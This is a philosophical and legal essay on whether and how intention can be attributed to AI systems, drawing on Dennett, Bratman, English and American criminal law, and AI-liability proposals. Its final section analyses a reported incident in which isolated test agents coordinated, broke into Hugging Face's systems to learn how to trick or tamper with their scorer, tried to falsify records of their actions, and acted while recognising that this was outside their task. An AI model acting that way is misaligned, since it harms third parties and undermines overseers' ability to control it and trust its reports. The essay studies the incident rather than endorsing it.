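The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can often predict a system best by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. He called this the *intentional stance*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) retells his example of a chess program. We can predict the program's next move much more easily by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by working through its code.

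Freire and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a useful method of prediction that implies nothing about what a system is really like. Dennett went further in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), where he held that to have beliefs and desires is simply to be a system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in many situations. If he is right, whether a machine intended something depends on the pattern of its behaviour, and an observer who infers its goal by inverse planning is using the right kind of evidence.

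An obvious objection to interpretationism is that it makes intention too common. People readily see pursuit and escape in films of moving triangles, and even a thermostat can be described as wanting to keep a room warm. An interpretationist can reply that the intentional stance is worth taking only if it predicts more than a simpler description does. The rule "it switches on below 20 degrees" already predicts everything the thermostat will do, but no rule that short predicts the moves of a good chess program. Armstrong and Mindermann raised a harder problem by showing that opposite values can explain the same behaviour equally well. Dennett's method avoids this problem by assuming that the system is rational, but that is part of what the observer is trying to find out.

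Philosophers disagree about how far the method applies to language models. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues object that better conversation might only strengthen the illusion. Philosophers also disagree about whether language models have communicative intentions, the intentions people have when they try to tell each other something. Carlos Montemayor argues that GPT-3 had none because it had no communicative goals or motives. Attah replies that language models may have them in a weak sense that depends on how much freedom they have within a system of choices. Freire and colleagues doubt that a large range of possible outputs is enough, and find no strong evidence that current models have intentions.

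Some favour Murray Shanahan's suggestion that a model's conversation resembles role-play. This is a good way to understand a chatbot that says it misses its family, but it is less helpful with a model that can act. If a model playing a burglar has access to real bank accounts, it may take real money, and anyone who wants to predict which account it will try next has to ask what the burglar wants.

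### A plan that the agent keeps to

In Bratman's planning theory, an intention is a state that settles what an agent will do and guides its later reasoning, like the intentions that a belief-desire-intention program stores. A pattern in behaviour is therefore not enough, but the theory does not require a separate will. A language model that works on a task for several days might have such a state in its written plan, if it works from the plan instead of starting afresh at each step.

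Keshet would object that a stored plan is no more a commitment than a shopping list is, because the program does not regard the plan as its own. One can reply that he is describing what responsibility requires, and that an agent can intend something without being responsible for it. A three-year-old can plan to take a biscuit when her father leaves the room, and wait until he does, although nobody would hold her responsible as they would an adult. On the planning theory, a machine can likewise have intentions without being responsible for what it does. The theory also attributes intentions to very simple programs, such as the robots that walked to holes in Tileworld, which some will think absurd. But it attributes to such a robot only the intention to reach a hole, and no understanding of why anyone would want to.

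### How criminal law grades intent

Criminal courts have to judge intention even though philosophers disagree about it. They usually grade a defendant's state of mind and require a higher grade for more serious offences. Many American states have adapted their grades from the Model Penal Code, a model statute. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) compares the Code's two highest grades with English law. The table applies all four grades to Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance.

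| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's "conscious object" | Bob burns the garage in order to get the money |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | He knows that Alice's car, parked inside, will burn too |
| Recklessness | The person consciously takes an unjustifiable risk | He knows that the fire may well spread to the house next door |
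| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | He never considers that someone might be asleep in the garage |

Below these is strict liability, which requires no particular state of mind.

A person can intend a result without wanting it for its own sake. Someone who goes to the dentist to have a tooth out intends the extraction, however much he dislikes it. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to hit his victim, and if the law held otherwise, people could go unpunished for attempts that were unlikely to succeed. A person also intends the means he uses to reach a further goal. In an English case of 1960, a man named Smith offered a mayor a bribe to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

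Foreseen side effects are harder, and the leading English case on them is *R v Woollin*. Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit something hard and died. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill the child or injure him seriously. The trial judge told the jury they could find intention if Woollin had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. In 1998 the House of Lords decided that this standard was too low and reduced his conviction from murder to manslaughter. In such a case, a jury may find intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions and he knew this. Lawyers still disagree about whether this knowledge is a kind of intention, called *oblique intent*, or only evidence of intention.

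The wording of the test also causes difficulty. Suppose a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to claim the insurance on its cargo, knowing that the bomb has only a one in ten chance of exploding. The passengers' deaths are far from certain, but they are virtually certain *if his plan succeeds*. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, proposed a definition that covers him, under which a person intends a side effect if they know that it would occur in the ordinary course of events if they achieved their purpose. The legal scholar J. C. Smith added an exception for people who are trying to prevent the same kind of harm they cause, such as a father who throws his child from a burning house to save her life.

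Of these grades, only purpose might require an inner act of will. In *R v Mohan* (1976), the judge described intention as a *decision* to bring about the offence, whether or not the defendant desired that result. This sounds like the act that Aquinas called choice. But the prosecution need not prove that the defendant first judged the act best and then separately willed it, and a "conscious object" could also be a plan in Bratman's sense. Knowledge and recklessness require only that the defendant acts while aware of something, and negligence does not require even that. The will matters mainly to an earlier question, whether the defendant acted voluntarily. Under the Model Penal Code, a reflex or a convulsion is not a voluntary act.

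In practice, jurors infer intent from what the defendant did and said. In another English case, *R v Moloney*, the trial judge told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside. English judges usually avoid defining intent for jurors, which may matter because people in the side-effect experiments were much readier to call a foreseen harm intentional than a foreseen benefit.

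### Judging the people behind the machine

Machines can't commit crimes, because the law does not treat them as persons. But if liability depends on intention, a company might avoid liability by giving work to a machine that has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways to prevent this, both of which courts already use with people and corporations. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They could also hold the people who design and use the program to an objective standard, judging them by whether they took reasonable care, regardless of what they were thinking.

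Suppose someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and the model invents several. If he is a public figure and sues for defamation in the United States, he must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a model. They compare the model to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, and would ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to test it and filter its output. A user who publishes the list would still be liable under roughly the ordinary rules.

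In a similar case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely stated that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding among other things that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice by the company. The court could decide this without considering whether ChatGPT had intentions.

The presumption that Ayres and Balkin propose is much stricter than the rule in *Woollin*. It resembles the rule in *DPP v Smith* (1961) that people intend the natural consequences of their acts, which English law soon abandoned because it came close to treating carelessness as intention. Ayres and Balkin can defend applying a stricter rule to machines. Courts ask what people were actually thinking partly to protect their liberty, since people who fear punishment for honest mistakes might stop speaking. A program has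 no liberty to protect, and the presumption serves only to hold the people behind it responsible.

Their approach assumes that the law can find a person to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that some AI agents act with no identifiable human responsible for them. She does not think that making them legal persons would help, because corporations, temples and rivers have had legal personality only through human officeholders whom a court could question and replace. Her objection shows that the law may also have to require someone to answer for each agent, but not that the agent's own intentions would be a useful substitute. If a court found an ownerless program guilty, there would still be nobody to pay the victim.

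### Defining intent for algorithms

Other lawyers think that courts can attribute intent to a machine without treating it as a person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) distinguish whether an AI system has legal status from whether its conduct counts as intentional under a particular legal rule. They propose factors for deciding whether conduct is intentional, and apply these to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. A finding of intent would help a court assign responsibility to people or companies.

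Ashton looks for definitions of intention precise enough to test on a program. He wants them to follow existing law so that programmers could rely on them in court. Most of the requirements come from legal cases. A program should count as directly intending both its aims and the means it uses to achieve them, even if success is unlikely. Foreseeability should depend on what the program predicted, not on what a reasonable person would have predicted.

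Oblique intent matters most, in his view, because a program is more likely to cause harm as a side effect than as its goal. It may also be easier to establish. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) offers definitions that do not require the investigator to know the program's utility function. Suppose that a program set Bob's insurance fire, and its records show that it estimated a 99 per cent chance of Alice's car burning if the garage did. Ward and colleagues' test, in which the outcome is guaranteed, would again class the loss of the car as unintended. A court that applied the 1993 definition could hold that the program had obliquely intended the loss, without establishing its utility function.

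Unlike a juror judging a person, an investigator may be able to inspect a program's internal workings, but Ashton recognises that this won't always help. A program that learned its policy without a model of the world may not predict the results of its actions, so a test based on its predictions would show no foresight, however dangerous the program was. A program could also avoid intending harm by making bad predictions. An objective standard would cover both cases, because the court would ask whether the developer should have tested the program for such harms. The two proposals can therefore work together: if a test shows that a program intends some harm, its owner will find it harder to claim ignorance, and if there is no prediction to examine, the court can still ask whether the owner was careful. Developers could also use Ashton's definitions. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing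 agents to obey human laws, some of which forbid an act only when the person has a certain intention.

### The motive in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI allowed two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the program that scored their tasks worked. But OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions,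 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The researchers had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included reasoning traces. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, they searched the traces for each agent's reasons for joining. The most common reason was to learn about the scorer to trick or tamper with it, though some agents wanted solutions to their own tasks or credentials they could share.

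The agents' situation supports this reading. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions. They had also found a way to produce the output that was supposed to prove success, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. That belief would have given them good reason to find out how the scorer worked.

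The traces are less certain evidence, since a model may settle on an action before it writes its reasons. It helps that the agents tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning, which suggests that they weren't writing it to mislead the scorer. However, Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they warn that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it read.

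The researchers also could not run the main model again, because OpenAI had withdrawn it, so they could not test whether new agents would still join an attack after being told exactly how the scorer worked. The attack did lose momentum after it had revealed nothing useful about the scorer, but this is weak evidence because many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time. The researchers have good grounds for preferring their account to the earlier one, but they have not confirmed it by experiment.

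OpenAI also explained the behaviour by a disposition. It writes in its technical report (quoted in Reece, 2026) that the agents rarely "gave up", even when their tasks appeared impossible. This explanation is compatible with the one that cites a motive. Stubbornness explains why a man whose first two shops have no rum goes on to a third, and wanting rum explains why he goes to a shop that sells it.

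On a policy account, the attribution is a claim about what would have changed the agents' behaviour. If they were after the scorer, publishing its design would have stopped most of them, but publishing the solutions would not have. A follower of Bratman would look for commitment, and there is some evidence of it. The agents assigned one another tasks and asked each other to hold off on certain steps, and one decided to respect such a request although many others were ignoring it. But hundreds of them dropped other projects within hours when a way into Hugging Face appeared. They seem to have been committed to fooling the scorer and to have treated the attack as one of several means.

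Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. This resembles akrasia, but would be akrasia only if they had judged it better, all things considered, to stay out. Their traces suggest they thought joining would be useful to the other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a discussion page for the report, quotes a passage about one agent that judged the activity malicious and took no part.

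On a faculty account, "motive" is a figure of speech here, and the question is what people at OpenAI intended or neglected. The case challenges the Vatican's claim that machines ultimately pursue goals that people gave them, since OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A defender of the claim could answer that the agents were still trying to pass a test that people had set. The Vatican also warns that people may lose control of systems that learn by themselves, and it holds people responsible for preventing this.

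Human employees who did the same would have broken in intentionally whichever of the two motives they had, because they would have intended the break-in as a means, as Smith intended the bribe. Since nobody can prosecute the agents, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care when it ran them with reduced safeguards and relied on barriers the agents could get around. A court could answer that without knowing the agents' motive, but a developer that wants to prevent another attack needs to know it. If the agents wanted solutions, the developer should guard the solutions better. If they wanted to fool the scorer because their tasks were impossible, it should also remove the impossible tasks, which the test's own creators estimated at 30 to 40 per cent of the total.
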